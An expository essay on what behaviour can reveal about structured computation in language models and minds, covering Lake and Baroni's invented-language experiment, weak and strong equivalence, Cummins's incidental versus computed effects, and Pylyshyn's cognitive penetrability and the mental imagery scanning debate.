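# What behaviour can show about structured computation inside language models

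## The question: from what a model does to how it does it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People judge such models mainly by their behaviour, asking questions and checking the answers. This shows what a model can do, but it is much less clear whether it also shows how the model does it, especially when the model handles a new combination of familiar parts. The model may represent the parts separately and apply a rule to them, or it may reach the same answer without representing them separately at all. Cognitive scientists faced this problem in studying people long before it arose with machines, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

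For example, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave a neural network short lessons in an invented language, in which strings of nonsense words stand for rows of coloured circles. In one version of the language, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one, "lug" a blue one and "zup" a yellow one. Three other words operate on their neighbours. "Fep" triples the word before it, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Blicket" puts the circle on its right between two copies of the circle on its left, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps whatever is on its two sides, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. The lesson has examples of all three, but "zup" appears only by itself, next to its yellow circle. The test then uses "zup" in longer strings, such as "zup blicket dax kiki lug", which means blue, yellow, red, yellow.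 The most systematic network they trained got every item in the test set right.

One explanation is that the network has a reusable rule. Something inside it represents the meaning of "zup", something else applies the "blicket" operation to whatever word appears next to "blicket", and the network combines the two. If so, the network needs no practice using "zup" in combinations, because the operation works the same way on any word.

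The crudest rival explanation, a lookup table with one stored answer for each stored string, cannot account for the result. As Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, such a table gives a learner nothing to go on when a new string arrives. A better rival is interpolation. Before the test, Lake and Baroni had trained the network on 100,000 lessons, each in its own randomly generated language, so it might treat a new lesson as falling somewhere among the old ones and produce an answer that fits the lessons nearby. The network must still register that "zup" goes with yellow, since the pairing of words and colours changed from lesson to lesson. But it could register this as a feature of the lesson as a whole, with no separate state for "zup" and no general operation for "blicket". We can call this the whole-pattern explanation. It is not far-fetched, since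 Lake and Baroni themselves conclude that their method works when a new lesson resembles the practised ones, and that it will not enable a standard network to handle lessons unlike them.

### Inside a language model

One could answer this question about an ordinary program by reading its code. A neural network has no such code to read because of how people make it.

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer recalculates every token's vector and can use the vectors of other tokens to do so. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the vector for "it" has to take up information from "class". How much information each token takes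 from each of the others, and what the layer does with it, depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers that set the strength of the connections in the network.

A forward pass is one run from the input through all the layers. It produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The context is the text a forward pass takes as input, which includes what the user typed and what the model has produced so far.

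The training program sets the model's weights by comparing its prediction with the token that came next, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its replies. Nobody writes down a procedure for the model to follow, so even though the trained weights work, researchers have to find out afterwards which procedure they carry out.

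In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so "learning a new word" can mean either changing the weights during training or using information in the context. Lake and Baroni's network learned "zup" entirely from the context, and no weights changed during the test. The network was small, with about 1.4 million weights, and was built for this one kind of task. But it was a transformer, the same basic design as today's language models. A chatbot also relies on the context when a user defines a made-up word and then uses it in a request.

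### What behaviour can display

Compositional generalisation is the correct handling of new combinations of parts that a system learned in other combinations. The "zup" item tests for this. A correct answer counts only if the combination was not already in the system's training data. Large language models are trained on text that covers nearly every kind of sentence, and Millière and Buckner note that it is hard to tell whether a model has generalised or was trained on something similar. Experimenters therefore use invented languages, so that they can control what the system is exposed to.

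Systematicity is a relation between abilities, in which being able to handle one combination goes with being able to handle its structural variants. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". This relation does not depend on how the abilities were acquired, so a network trained on both sentences could be systematic about them without having generalised. A network could also generalise without being systematic, for instance by handling "zup blicket dax" correctly the first time it appears but failing on "dax blicket zup".

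In structured internal computation, separate internal states represent the parts of an input, and the same operations combine those states across different inputs. According to the reusable-rule explanation, Lake and Baroni's network works this way. This computation happens between the input and the output, so no list of answers contains it, whereas the two properties above are patterns in answers.

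A mind can behave systematically without analysing sentences into parts. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) imagine minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where R is a relation between a and b. A mind could store these as four unanalysed items on a list. Its behaviour would be perfectly systematic, because it would handle every sentence and every variant, and for so small a language the list is probably the most efficient arrangement. But a list doesn't explain why all four sentences occur together, since it could just as easily contain only three of them.

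Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude from this that systematicity was never simply a behavioural notion, because the original debate was about explaining the pattern rather than producing it. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, address the same ambiguity by distinguishing systematicity in behaviour from systematicity in the representations behind it. The disagreement is partly verbal. If we use "systematicity" for the pattern of abilities and "structured internal computation" for the machinery that might account for it, we can ask whether the pattern is good evidence for the machinery. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that it is in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988).

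Behavioural evidence can mislead in both directions. Vegner and colleagues recall a task from animal research in which an animal sees a pair of items, such as two red shapes, and has to choose another pair with the same relation, in this case two blue shapes rather than a red one and a blue one. Researchers took success as evidence that the animals understood "same" and "different". Later work found that some animals were responding to how varied the display was, which gives the right choice without comparing the items. Failure can mislead too, because a network might compute with separate parts in its early layers and still answer badly if a later stage corrupts the result.

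### Same outputs, different steps

Cognitive science has two terms for this distinction. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also do so by the same algorithm, or step-by-step procedure. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, describes strong equivalence in terms of the states a system goes through to produce its behaviour and the rules that determine their order.

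Two programs for putting numbers in order make the difference concrete. Selection sort looks through the whole list for the smallest number and swaps it into first place, then looks through the remainder for the next smallest and swaps that into second place, and so on to the end. Insertion sort works more like a card player picking up a hand. It keeps a sorted stretch at the front of the list, and on each pass it takes the next number along and slots it into its proper place in that stretch. Here are both programs at work on the list 3, 4, 2, 1:

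| | Selection sort | Insertion sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| After pass 1 | 1, 4, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| After pass 2 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2, 3, 4, 1 |
| After pass 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The programs end with the same list here and would do so for any list of numbers, so they are weakly equivalent. According to Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, strong equivalence also requires every intermediate state of one program to correspond to exactly one state of the other. And if one program goes from state S₁ to state S₂, the other must go from the counterpart of S₁ to the counterpart of S₂.

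The rows of the table can't simply be paired off, as a second list shows. If both programs start on 1, 4, 2, 3, selection sort finds the smallest number already in front and changes nothing. After one pass it therefore holds 1, 4, 2, 3, just as it did with the original list. Insertion sort holds 1, 4, 2, 3 after one pass on the new list, but held 3, 4, 2, 1 after one pass on the original. One state of selection sort would therefore have to be paired with two different states of insertion sort, because after one pass only insertion sort's state still shows which of the two lists it started with.

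Someone who saw only the finished lists could not discover any of this, however many they saw. The same is true beyond sorting. Buller points out that if one algorithm computes something, indefinitely many do, because one can always add unnecessary steps. For example, a rule that ends by adding n and a rule that ends by adding 2n − n agree on every input but pass through different states. Correct answers can therefore establish only weak equivalence.

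In practice they establish less than that. Weak equivalence is a claim about all inputs, and a test only ever covers some of them. Buller discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, in which a computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and then 126. One rule that fits is

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

For each of the first five numbers, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and the output is n. At 6 the product is 120, so the output is no longer n. A tester who assumed that the machine returns its input, and who stopped at 5, would have predicted every output correctly.

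The obvious remedy is to test on carefully chosen new inputs, an idea philosophers had early. Russin and colleagues describe an example from Gareth Evans, a language whose ten names and ten predicates form a hundred possible sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a way of joining them, while another might have a separate axiom for each sentence. Both would understand the same hundred sentences. Evans proposed teaching the speaker one sentence with a new name, Fz, and seeing whether the speaker then understands Gz and Hz. Lake and Baroni's "zup" items follow the same plan. The speaker with a hundred axioms would fail this test. But passing it does not show that a speaker uses words and a rule, because some third system may also handle the larger set of sentences. The whole-pattern explanation describes such a system.

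### Where the explanations part

If two systems were weakly equivalent on every possible input, a user who cared only about answers could ignore the difference between them, though they might still differ in speed or in how they behave when something inside them breaks. But agreement on a test usually shows only that two systems agree on that test, and the reusable rule and the whole-pattern route lead to different expectations beyond it. A rule for repeating a word n times should work as well for nine repetitions as for eight, whereas interpolation should work where training was dense and fail outside that range.

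Goodale and Mascarenhas ran this comparison on one of Lake and Baroni's networks. In the training lessons, words like "fep" had always produced rows of two to eight circles. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the lesson the same and changed only the number of repetitions. The network could learn a rule that repeats a circle two to eight times, but not nine times. It also failed to learn a rule that repeats a circle once, which just leaves the circle unchanged. A limit on memory or answer length could explain the failure at nine, but not the failure at one. Between two and eight, accuracy fell as the rows grew longer, in line with how rarely those lengths had appeared in training.

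This result counts heavily against a general rule of repetition. It counts less heavily against structured internal computation, since a network could have separate states for its words and an operation that combines them, but the operation might work only on a limited range of inputs. The perfect score on the original test items did not predict the failure at nine or at one. Anyone who took that score as proof of a rule would have expected success at both, and relying on a model for untried inputs carries the same kind of risk.

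## Computed effects and incidental effects

Two systems that give the same answers can differ in how long they take, which problems slow them down, and how they fail when a part breaks. These differences are evidence about the steps between input and output if they come from those steps. The philosopher Robert Cummins drew a distinction that helps to tell whether they do in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000).

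Psychologists have found many regularities that they call effects. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a speaker's mouth tend to hear the consonant that the mouth seems to be making. Cummins points out that the name describes this regularity but doesn't explain it. Psychologists also want to explain capacities, such as seeing depth, learning a language or multiplying. People knew they could see depth before psychology existed, whereas effects usually take experiments to discover. Cummins thinks capacities are the main thing psychology has to explain, and that many effects are by-products of the way a system exercises a capacity.

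### Three machines that multiply

He illustrates this with two imaginary machines. M1 multiplies by partial products, the method children learn at school. To multiply 27 by 32, it multiplies 27 by 2 to get 54, multiplies 27 by 3 to get 81, shifts the 81 one place to make 810, and adds 54 and 810 to get 864. M2 starts from zero and adds 27 thirty-two times. The machines always give the same product, but the work they do depends on the multiplier (here 32) in different ways:

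| Multiplier | M1: partial products | M2: additions |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 12 |
| 24 | 2 | 24 |
| 99 | 2 | 99 |
| 100 | 3 | 100 |

Going from 12 to 24 doubles M2's time and leaves M1's roughly unchanged. Going from 99 to 100 requires only one more addition from M2, about 1% more work, but it gives M1 a third digit to process (assuming that M1 treats a zero like any other digit). An observer could therefore tell the machines apart by timing them.

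Cummins calls M2's pattern the "linearity effect" because the time rises linearly with the multiplier. (His printed text twice has "M1" here, but the argument only makes sense for M2.) The time rises because each addition takes time, and no step in M2 calculates how long the answer should take. The linearity is therefore an incidental effect, a regularity that follows from a system's algorithm or architecture without the system calculating it.

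M3 multiplies too, but it also calculates how long a repeated-addition machine would take and delays its answer until then. Suppose M2 needs a tenth of a second for each addition, and M3 multiplies by partial products. Given 27 times 32, M3 finds the product almost at once. It then multiplies 32 by a tenth of a second and waits until 3.2 seconds have passed since the question, which is when M2 also answers. But in M3 the linear relation between response time and the multiplier is a computed effect, because M3 calculates the delay just as it calculates the product, 864.

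An observer who sees the straight line and concludes "this machine adds repeatedly" is right about M2 and wrong about M3. Inferring an algorithm from an effect depends on the effect being incidental, and observing the effect doesn't show whether it is. Cummins sees the same problem in psychologists' dispute over whether mental imagery involves turning a picture-like representation or estimating how long a real object would take to turn.

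### What an incidental effect can show

M2's slowness with large multipliers helps us decide between theories of how M2 multiplies, though nobody would construct a theory just to explain it. Cummins's more realistic example is parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. He reports that Smolensky, Legendre and Miyata showed in 1992 that for any parser written in a particular symbolic programming language, one can construct a neural network that gives the same parses. We therefore couldn't tell the program from the network by comparing their parses, but according to Cummins they would have very different incidental effects.

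He doesn't say which effects, but some candidates are easy to think of. A program that works through a sentence step by step might take longer on nested clauses, while a network with a fixed number of layers might take the same time on any sentence it can handle. Removing one rule from the program might stop it from parsing one construction without affecting the rest, whereas removing a few units from the network might make many parses slightly worse.

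Incidental effects can also help distinguish two models whose predicted answers differ only slightly. If one model predicts that people will get 96% of a set of problems right and another predicts 97%, an experimenter could attribute the difference to measurement error, but a large difference in predicted response times would be harder to dismiss.

Even a truly incidental effect may be consistent with more than one algorithm. Suppose a machine finds 27 × 32 by reading down a printed list of the multiples of 27 from the top until it reaches line 32. Its running time also increases linearly with the multiplier, and nothing in it calculates that time, but unlike M2 it never adds anything. The two machines would differ in how errors spread. If M2 makes a mistake on the tenth addition, every later total is wrong too, while a misprint on line ten of the list affects only one answer.

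How a theory arrives at its prediction also matters. Someone could predict all of M2's times from the formula "a tenth of a second times the multiplier" without knowing anything about additions. Cummins makes the general point with tide tables, which people used to predict the tides for centuries before Newton explained why tides occur. M2's times support the hypothesis of repeated addition because they follow from its steps. They would not support a theory of partial products in this way if someone simply added the formula to it.

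### Exposing M3

Cummins thinks it might be quite difficult, but not necessarily impossible, to tell M3 from a real repeated adder by its behaviour. He suggests three ways to do it.

If an engineer disabled M3's timing part and left the multiplier running, M3 would give correct products at M1's speeds. The same change is impossible in M2, because its delay is the time its additions take. A faster adder would shorten M2's times, but multiplying by 24 would still take twice as long as multiplying by 12. This test requires access to the inside of the machine, or a breakdown that happens to disable only the timing part, and it can fail to detect a computed delay. M3 might use the same circuit to multiply 27 by 32 and to multiply 32 by a tenth of a second. Damage to that circuit would then disrupt both the products and the delays, as damage to M2's adder would.

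With very large inputs, timing alone can distinguish M3 from M2. M3 takes time to calculate its delays, and Cummins notes that this time might not grow linearly. Suppose M3 uses an inefficient method that takes n²/10,000 seconds for a multiplier of n. For a multiplier of 12, this is about 0.014 seconds, well within the 1.2 seconds that M2 takes. At 1,000, the calculation takes 100 seconds, exactly as long as M2. At 2,000, it takes 400 seconds against M2's 200, so M3 answers far too late to match M2.

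A better-designed M3 would pass this test. Multiplying 2,000 by a tenth takes hardly longer than multiplying 12 by a tenth, so M3 would have more time to spare as the inputs grew. Very small inputs would then be a better test, because M3 can delay an answer but can't give one before computing it. If its calculations take 0.2 seconds in total, it will be too slow for a multiplier of 1, which takes M2 only 0.1 seconds.

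Cummins also suggests testing whether the effect is cognitively penetrable, which roughly means that it changes in a sensible way when someone gives the system new information. Suppose M3 accepts instructions, and a user tells it that the adder it imitates now needs only a twentieth of a second per addition. If M3 then answers 27 times 32 after 1.6 seconds, with no change to its hardware, it must be calculating the delay. Cummins holds that a penetrable effect cannot be incidental. This test doesn't require opening the machine, but it only works if the machine can take in the relevant information. An M3 with a tenth of a second fixed in its circuits wouldn't respond to the new information, even though it would still be calculating its delays. A positive result on any of these tests is therefore strong evidence against M2, but a negative result is much weaker evidence for it.

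### Algorithm, architecture and training data

Incidental effects have different sources. M2 takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12 because of its algorithm. If the same program ran on a chip twice as fast, both times would halve and the ratio would stay the same. Each addition takes a tenth of a second because of the functional architecture, meaning the system's built-in operations and limits. If M2 could store only numbers of at most eight digits, that limit would also be part of the architecture, and no method of multiplying would work once the product passed 99,999,999.

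The boundary between algorithm and architecture depends on the level of description. An engineer can describe a circuit in terms of logic gates, and then describe the gates in terms of transistors and resistors. Cummins observes that "transistor" is also a functional term, for a component whose workings are not in question at that point. Similarly, multiplying by a single digit is one of M1's basic operations, but M1 might carry it out by repeated addition. Multiplying by 19 would then take longer than multiplying by 12, because 19 would require ten additions (1 + 9) and 12 only three (1 + 2). This difference in time is an effect of M1's architecture if single-digit multiplication counts as basic, and an effect of an algorithm if it doesn't. Anyone who calls an effect architectural should therefore say which operations they are treating as basic.

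In a trained system, an effect can also come from the training data. The limits on repetition that Goodale and Mascarenhas found in Lake and Baroni's network matched the range of row lengths in its training lessons. Researchers could test this explanation directly by training the same network on rows of up to twelve circles and seeing whether the upper limit moves. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) compares this kind of experiment to controlled rearing, in which researchers raise animals under chosen conditions. It also describes a complementary experiment, which changes the model's architecture or internal parameters.

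These sources aren't entirely separate. Training data affects a network by setting its weights, and the weights determine which algorithm it runs, so a limit that comes from the data can also be explained by the algorithm. Knowing that an effect comes from the data tells us what to change during training to remove it, but not whether it is incidental. For example, one could train a network on M2's response times until it could predict the time for any new multiplication, then add a timer that waits that long before releasing the product. The linearity in the system's response times would come from the data, but the system would also be computing it.

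This makes it hard to interpret human-like effects in language models. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) turned psychological experiments into text and tried them on GPT-3, an early large language model. They found four human effects, including the distance effect, in which people find two numbers easier to compare when they are further apart. They did not find anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. They then asked whether GPT-3 imitated these effects or reinvented them.

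If GPT-3 learned the distance effect from patterns in human writing, the result may reflect that writing more than how the model handles numbers. If the effect comes from how the model represents quantities, it is evidence about that representation. The absence of anchoring is slight evidence against wholesale imitation, since anchoring is one of the best-known effects in psychology and is widely described in text. But a written version of the experiment may have failed to elicit it. Training models on different text would be more informative than testing for more effects.

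### When a side effect becomes useful

The distinction gets harder to apply when somebody starts to use an incidental effect. Suppose a clerk whose office has an M2 notices that it takes longer when the multiplier is large, and begins to use the delay to catch typing errors. If she meant to multiply by 12 and the machine is still running after five seconds, she has probably typed 120. The delay now serves as a signal to her, but M2 itself has not changed, and its delay is still incidental.

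If the manufacturer offers a faster machine and the office turns it down because the clerk relies on the delay, then the delay helps explain why M2 is still on the desk. This gives the delay a function in something like the biological sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* gives the example of stotting, the high, stiff-legged leaping of antelopes, one function of which is to show predators that the antelope has detected them. An effect can have this kind of function without anything calculating it, so M2's delay is still incidental in Cummins's sense. The delay would become a computed effect if the manufacturer sold the office an M3, a faster machine with a timer that reproduced the old delays, though the clerk might never notice the change.

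Some cases are mixed. An engineer could attach a part to M2 that measures how long each multiplication takes and lights a lamp if the time exceeds ten seconds. The lamp's behaviour is a computed effect, since the new part compares a measured time with a threshold, but the delay it measures is still incidental. Showing that a system uses one of its own regularities therefore doesn't show that it computes that regularity.

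### Does the observer decide what is incidental?

Someone could also use M2 as an egg timer, entering a multiplier of 1,800 for a three-minute delay and ignoring the product. The capacity of interest is then keeping time, and the product seems incidental. One could therefore object to the whole distinction on the grounds that "incidental" only means "incidental to whatever the observer happens to care about". Cummins's wording is open to this objection, since he describes effects as incidental to the exercise of "some capacity of interest". In an earlier book, which Weiskopf quotes in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Cummins also says that alternative interpretations of the steps inside a system "are not competitors".

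The objection is right that an effect is always incidental to some capacity, and that the observer chooses which capacity to study. But that choice doesn't settle whether a system calculates a given quantity. Weiskopf points out that Cummins himself requires independent evidence for the smaller capacities into which an analysis breaks a larger one. If we explain a child's ability to divide by saying that she copies, multiplies and adds numbers, we need separate evidence that she can do those things. We might also find that she divides in some other way. By the same standard, anyone who says that M2 calculates delays needs some evidence beyond the delays themselves.

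An objector could argue that M2 does represent the delay. M2 must keep count of the additions it has left, and each takes a tenth of a second, so one could read the counter as showing the time remaining in tenths of a second. Weiskopf allows that, on Cummins's view, more than one reading may fit the same inner structure. He says that whether there is a fact about which reading is right depends on an account of what gives inner states their meaning, and he leaves that question open.

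We can tell M2 and M3 apart without answering that question. If an engineer halves the speed of the multiplying part of each machine, M2's counter still counts additions, but each addition now takes a fifth of a second, so 27 times 32 takes 6.4 seconds. M3 takes slightly longer to find the product but then waits slightly less, so it still answers after 3.2 seconds. M3 has a state that sets the time of its answer, and it adjusts the wait to match, which M2's counter does not do, whatever an observer calls it.

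Computed effects are harder to tell from incidental ones when nobody can specify the capacity in advance. Multiplication has one correct answer for each pair of numbers, so it is clear which effects belong to the capacity and which are incidental. Cummins contrasts this with chess, where good players choose different moves in the same position, and one player may choose differently on different days. In practice, he says, the only way to specify a chess function is to write an algorithm for it. If a chess program tends to exchange queens early, there may be no clear answer to whether this is part of its capacity to play chess or a side effect of how it plays. Holding a conversation is like chess in this respect. Lake and Baroni's invented languages are more like multiplication, because the rules for words like "blicket" fix the right answer to every string before anyone tests the network.

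## Cognitive penetrability as a test

One of Cummins's suggestions for exposing M3 was to tell it something new and see whether its response times changed to fit. The idea comes from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who set it out in a 1980 article and at greater length in a 1984 book. He wanted to know which regularities in human behaviour come from the way the mind is built and which come from what people know or want. He used the test in a long dispute over whether mental images are like pictures, and that dispute also shows most of the test's weaknesses.

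### Knowledge and architecture

Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, imagines a box that puts out electrical pulses. Pairs of short pulses usually come before single ones, but the order reverses after a certain sequence of long and short pulses. A program that reproduces this behaviour would be easy to write but would reveal almost nothing about how the box works. The box is sending English words in Morse code, where one short pulse stands for E, two for I, and long-short-long-short for C. The pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sends German words instead, the pattern disappears, even though the wiring is the same.

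For Pylyshyn, a system's functional architecture includes the way it encodes, stores and retrieves information. The box's architecture is the same whichever language it sends. Systems with different hardware can also share an architecture in this sense. Two calculators made from different parts can store numbers to the same length, and both then round off long answers for the same reason. *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* calls the built-in operations primitives. Psychologists explain a complex operation by breaking it down into primitives, but they have to explain a primitive by physics or biology.

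*Mental imagery* (Pylyshyn, 2002) includes in its definition of the mind's architecture the further condition that changes in knowledge, goals or other representations do not directly alter the architecture. Deciding to take a drug, or to repeat an action thousands of times, could eventually change someone's architecture, but only through the effects of the drug or the repetition.

### The criterion

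In *Computation and cognition* (1980), Pylyshyn calls a function cognitively impenetrable if purely cognitive factors, such as goals, beliefs and inferences, cannot influence it. In *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (1999), he calls a system cognitively penetrable if what it computes is sensitive to the person's goals and beliefs "in a semantically coherent way", which means that the change has some logical relation to what the person knows.

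In the sentence "John gave the book to Fred because he finished reading it," most readers assume that "he" is John. If they know that John had promised Fred the book as a reward for finishing it, they may take "he" to be Fred instead. Pylyshyn uses this example to show that how people interpret a pronoun is penetrable, because the new interpretation follows from the new information by ordinary reasoning.

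An effect is penetrable only if the meaning of the instruction matters, so a paraphrase should work about as well as the original wording. A shouted instruction might startle people into answering faster, but that change would not count, because a shout in a language they didn't know would do the same.

The argument from penetrability runs as follows:

1. A person's architecture does not change directly when her beliefs or goals change.
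2. This effect does change with her beliefs or goals, in a way that their content explains.
3. So her architecture alone does not produce this effect.

The word "alone" matters because the architecture always contributes something. The Morse box needs its wiring to send words in any language, and readers need a memory to use what they know about John and Fred. The conclusion also leaves open what else is involved. People might work out the effect from something they believe, or their beliefs might only lead them to choose one method over another.

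### Effects that resist instruction

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Someone who measures the lines will believe and say that they are equal, but they will still look unequal to her. Harnad (2000), in *Re: Pylyshyn on Cognitive Architecture*, gives the example of the moon, which looks bigger near the horizon even to people who know that its size hasn't changed. How the lines or the moon look is impenetrable, at least to knowledge of their actual size.

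The visual system may still compute the illusion, rather than produce it as an incidental effect. Pylyshyn argues that an early stage of vision, which works out the shapes of surfaces from the light reaching the eyes, is impenetrable but still carries out complex computations. He describes a drawing by the psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa in which one shape partly covers another. The complete octagons on either side make it reasonable to guess that the partly covered shape is an octagon too, but people see a more complicated, lopsided shape continuing behind the cover. The visual system has constructed the hidden part by its own principles, without using the evidence nearby. An effect can therefore resist instruction because the part of the system that computes it has no access to the instruction, as with an M3 whose delays are fixed in its circuits.

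An experimenter who doesn't try hard enough can mistake a penetrable response for an impenetrable one. Harnad contrasts the moon with the Monty Hall puzzle. In the puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows has no prize behind it, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, but many people insist that it makes no difference. Harnad classes the puzzle as penetrable, "though it takes quite a while to penetrate", so an experimenter who explained it once and gave up would wrongly class it as impenetrable.

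Pylyshyn accordingly treats impenetrability as necessary but not sufficient for attributing an effect to the architecture of the imagery system. (The printed sentence has "penetrability", which would contradict the rest of his argument.)

### Scanning an imagined map

People who picture a familiar room often feel that they are looking at something inside their heads. In *The medium and the message in mental imagery*, Kosslyn (1981) developed this into a theory that a mental image is a temporary data structure in an analogue spatial medium, where longer distances in the scene correspond to longer distances in the image, as on a paper map. Pylyshyn thought the information in an image might instead be stored as a description. "The well is 200 metres from the hut" describes a distance ten times as long as "the well is 20 metres from the hut" does, but the two sentences are almost the same length.

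If mental images have something like distance in them, it should take longer to shift attention further across one. Kosslyn had found this in an earlier experiment, but the result had another possible explanation. Someone who scans an imagined speedboat from the motor to the anchor passes more parts than someone who stops at the porthole, so she might take longer because she is going through a longer list of parts.

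Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, separated the effect of distance from the effect of the number of items scanned. Twelve students pictured three letters on a line, focused on one end, then scanned to a named letter to check whether it was a capital. On the original drawing, that letter was about 5, 10 or 15 cm away, with zero, one or two other letters in between. Scanning took longer when there were more letters in between, which a plain list would explain, but it also took longer over greater distances, by the same amount however many letters were in between, which a plain list would not explain.

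Two of the students noticed the effect of distance during the task, so Kosslyn and colleagues designed a second experiment whose purpose would be harder to guess. Eleven students memorised a map of a fictional island with seven locations, including a hut, a well and a lake. The 21 distances between pairs of locations were all different. The students practised drawing the map until they could place every location within 0.64 cm of its true position.

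The students then pictured the map, focused on one location and heard a second word. If the word named something on the map, they imagined a black speck flying there in a straight line and pressed a button when it arrived. If it didn't, as in half the trials, they pressed a different button. Kosslyn and colleagues averaged the students' times for each pair of locations and found that the averages rose almost linearly with distance, with a correlation of 0.97. None of the students reported suspecting the hypothesis.

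A third experiment used the same map with different instructions. Eleven new students focused on the first location as before, but then only had to decide as fast as possible whether the second object was on the map. They answered faster than the earlier group, and the correlation between time and distance was 0.09. Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that these students had answered without consulting their images. Another eleven mentally zoomed in on the first location until the rest of the island was out of view, and had to "see" the second object before answering. The instructions didn't mention scanning or a speck, but the correlation was 0.89.

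### The explanation from tacit knowledge

Pylyshyn accepts that people take longer to scan further across a mental image, but he thinks this is because they know what it is like to look at a real map. When an experimenter asks them to imagine scanning one, they take the task to be simulating what would happen if they saw it. They know that it takes longer to travel between places that are further apart, so they make the imagined journey last longer. Pylyshyn compares this to imagining a performance of the *Minute Waltz* in vivid detail. If someone finished in five seconds, we would think she hadn't done what we asked, and an imagined performance that took about a minute would tell us little about the medium of her imagination.

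He calls this knowledge tacit because people can use it without being able to state it, as they do with the grammar of their language. On this account, the scanning times are like M3's delays, because the participant's estimate of how long the journey should take determines when she presses the button.

If so, the effect should disappear when the task no longer calls for an imagined journey. Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon tested this with a real map that had a light at each location. When a participant turned on one light, the previous one went out. The participants then imagined the same map and pressed a button when they could "see" the lit location. Their response times were unrelated to the distance between the lights.

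In another of Pylyshyn's experiments, people memorised a map, focused on one place, and then had to give the compass direction from a second place back to the first. This required them to refer to their image and take up the viewpoint of the second place, but the task put little emphasis on how they moved from one place to the other. Again, the distance between the places had no effect on how long they took. *Mental imagery* gives no figures for either experiment, so it is hard to say how small an effect they could have detected, though one as regular as in the original map experiment would have been difficult to miss.

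The compass experiment seems the more informative of the two. People can imagine one light going out and another coming on without scanning a map, so a defender of the picture theory can say that the first variant didn't involve scanning. That reply is harder to make about the compass task, which requires people to attend to one place on an image and then to another. The defender would have to argue that the participants worked out the directions without using their images, as Kosslyn and colleagues argued about the students who answered quickly.

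### What the variants show about images

Both sides can therefore accept that the distance effect appears under some instructions and not others. Kosslyn and colleagues say it disappears when people stop scanning their images. Pylyshyn replies that people can imagine scanning quickly, slowly or at a changing speed, or imagine hopping from place to place, so the times depend on what they choose to imagine.

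The freedom to vary the speed is weak evidence against a spatial medium. People can also cross a real room at different speeds, and with practice they could make every crossing last ten seconds, but the room would still have a length. Hopping is stronger evidence, because nobody can get from one wall of a room to the other without passing through the space in between, and Pylyshyn's participants seem to have moved between places in their images without doing so.

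Picture theorists can reply that the space in an image is only functional, like an array in a computer, whose cells the program treats as rows and columns wherever they are stored. Pylyshyn objects that nothing in the array makes two cells neighbours or makes a program visit the cells in a particular order, so a program can jump from one corner to the opposite corner without visiting the cells between. The theorist could add a rule that scanning must visit every cell on the way, but then the rule would predict the times and the array would explain very little. Adding this rule has the same fault as adding a formula for M2's times to a theory of partial products.

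The tacit-knowledge account also risks explaining too much. Pylyshyn says that if imagery results didn't match what happens in seeing, the obvious explanation would be that people didn't know how things look or had misunderstood the instructions. Almost any result could therefore be made to fit the account. For example, people take longer to report whether an imagined mouse has whiskers if they imagine the mouse as tiny. Pylyshyn suggests comparing a small, sharp image with a large, blurred one. He knew of nobody who had done this, but he thought the result would have to match real seeing unless people misunderstood the task. The experiments that changed the instructions are better evidence for his view because their results could have contradicted it.

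### Prediction and expectation

If people use their knowledge of seeing to produce the scanning effect, perhaps they should be able to predict it. Pylyshyn reports that Denis and Carfantan asked people in 1985 to predict the results of imagery experiments such as mental scanning, and they were often wrong. He replies that the questions tested people's theories about psychology, whereas his explanation requires only that they know what it would be like to see the event. This is a fair distinction, since a person can catch a ball without being able to predict the results of an experiment on catching. But it also means that wrong predictions hardly count against his explanation, so correct predictions don't support it much either.

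Finke and Pinker raised a more specific problem in 1982. In their task, people took longer to judge that an arrow pointed to a dot when the dot was further away. Other people predicted this correctly but did not predict that times would also be longer at the shortest distance. Pylyshyn suspects that a different mechanism caused the slow responses there, perhaps crowding in visual attention. If he is right, one curve can contain both a penetrable effect and an impenetrable one, and experimenters should test its parts separately.

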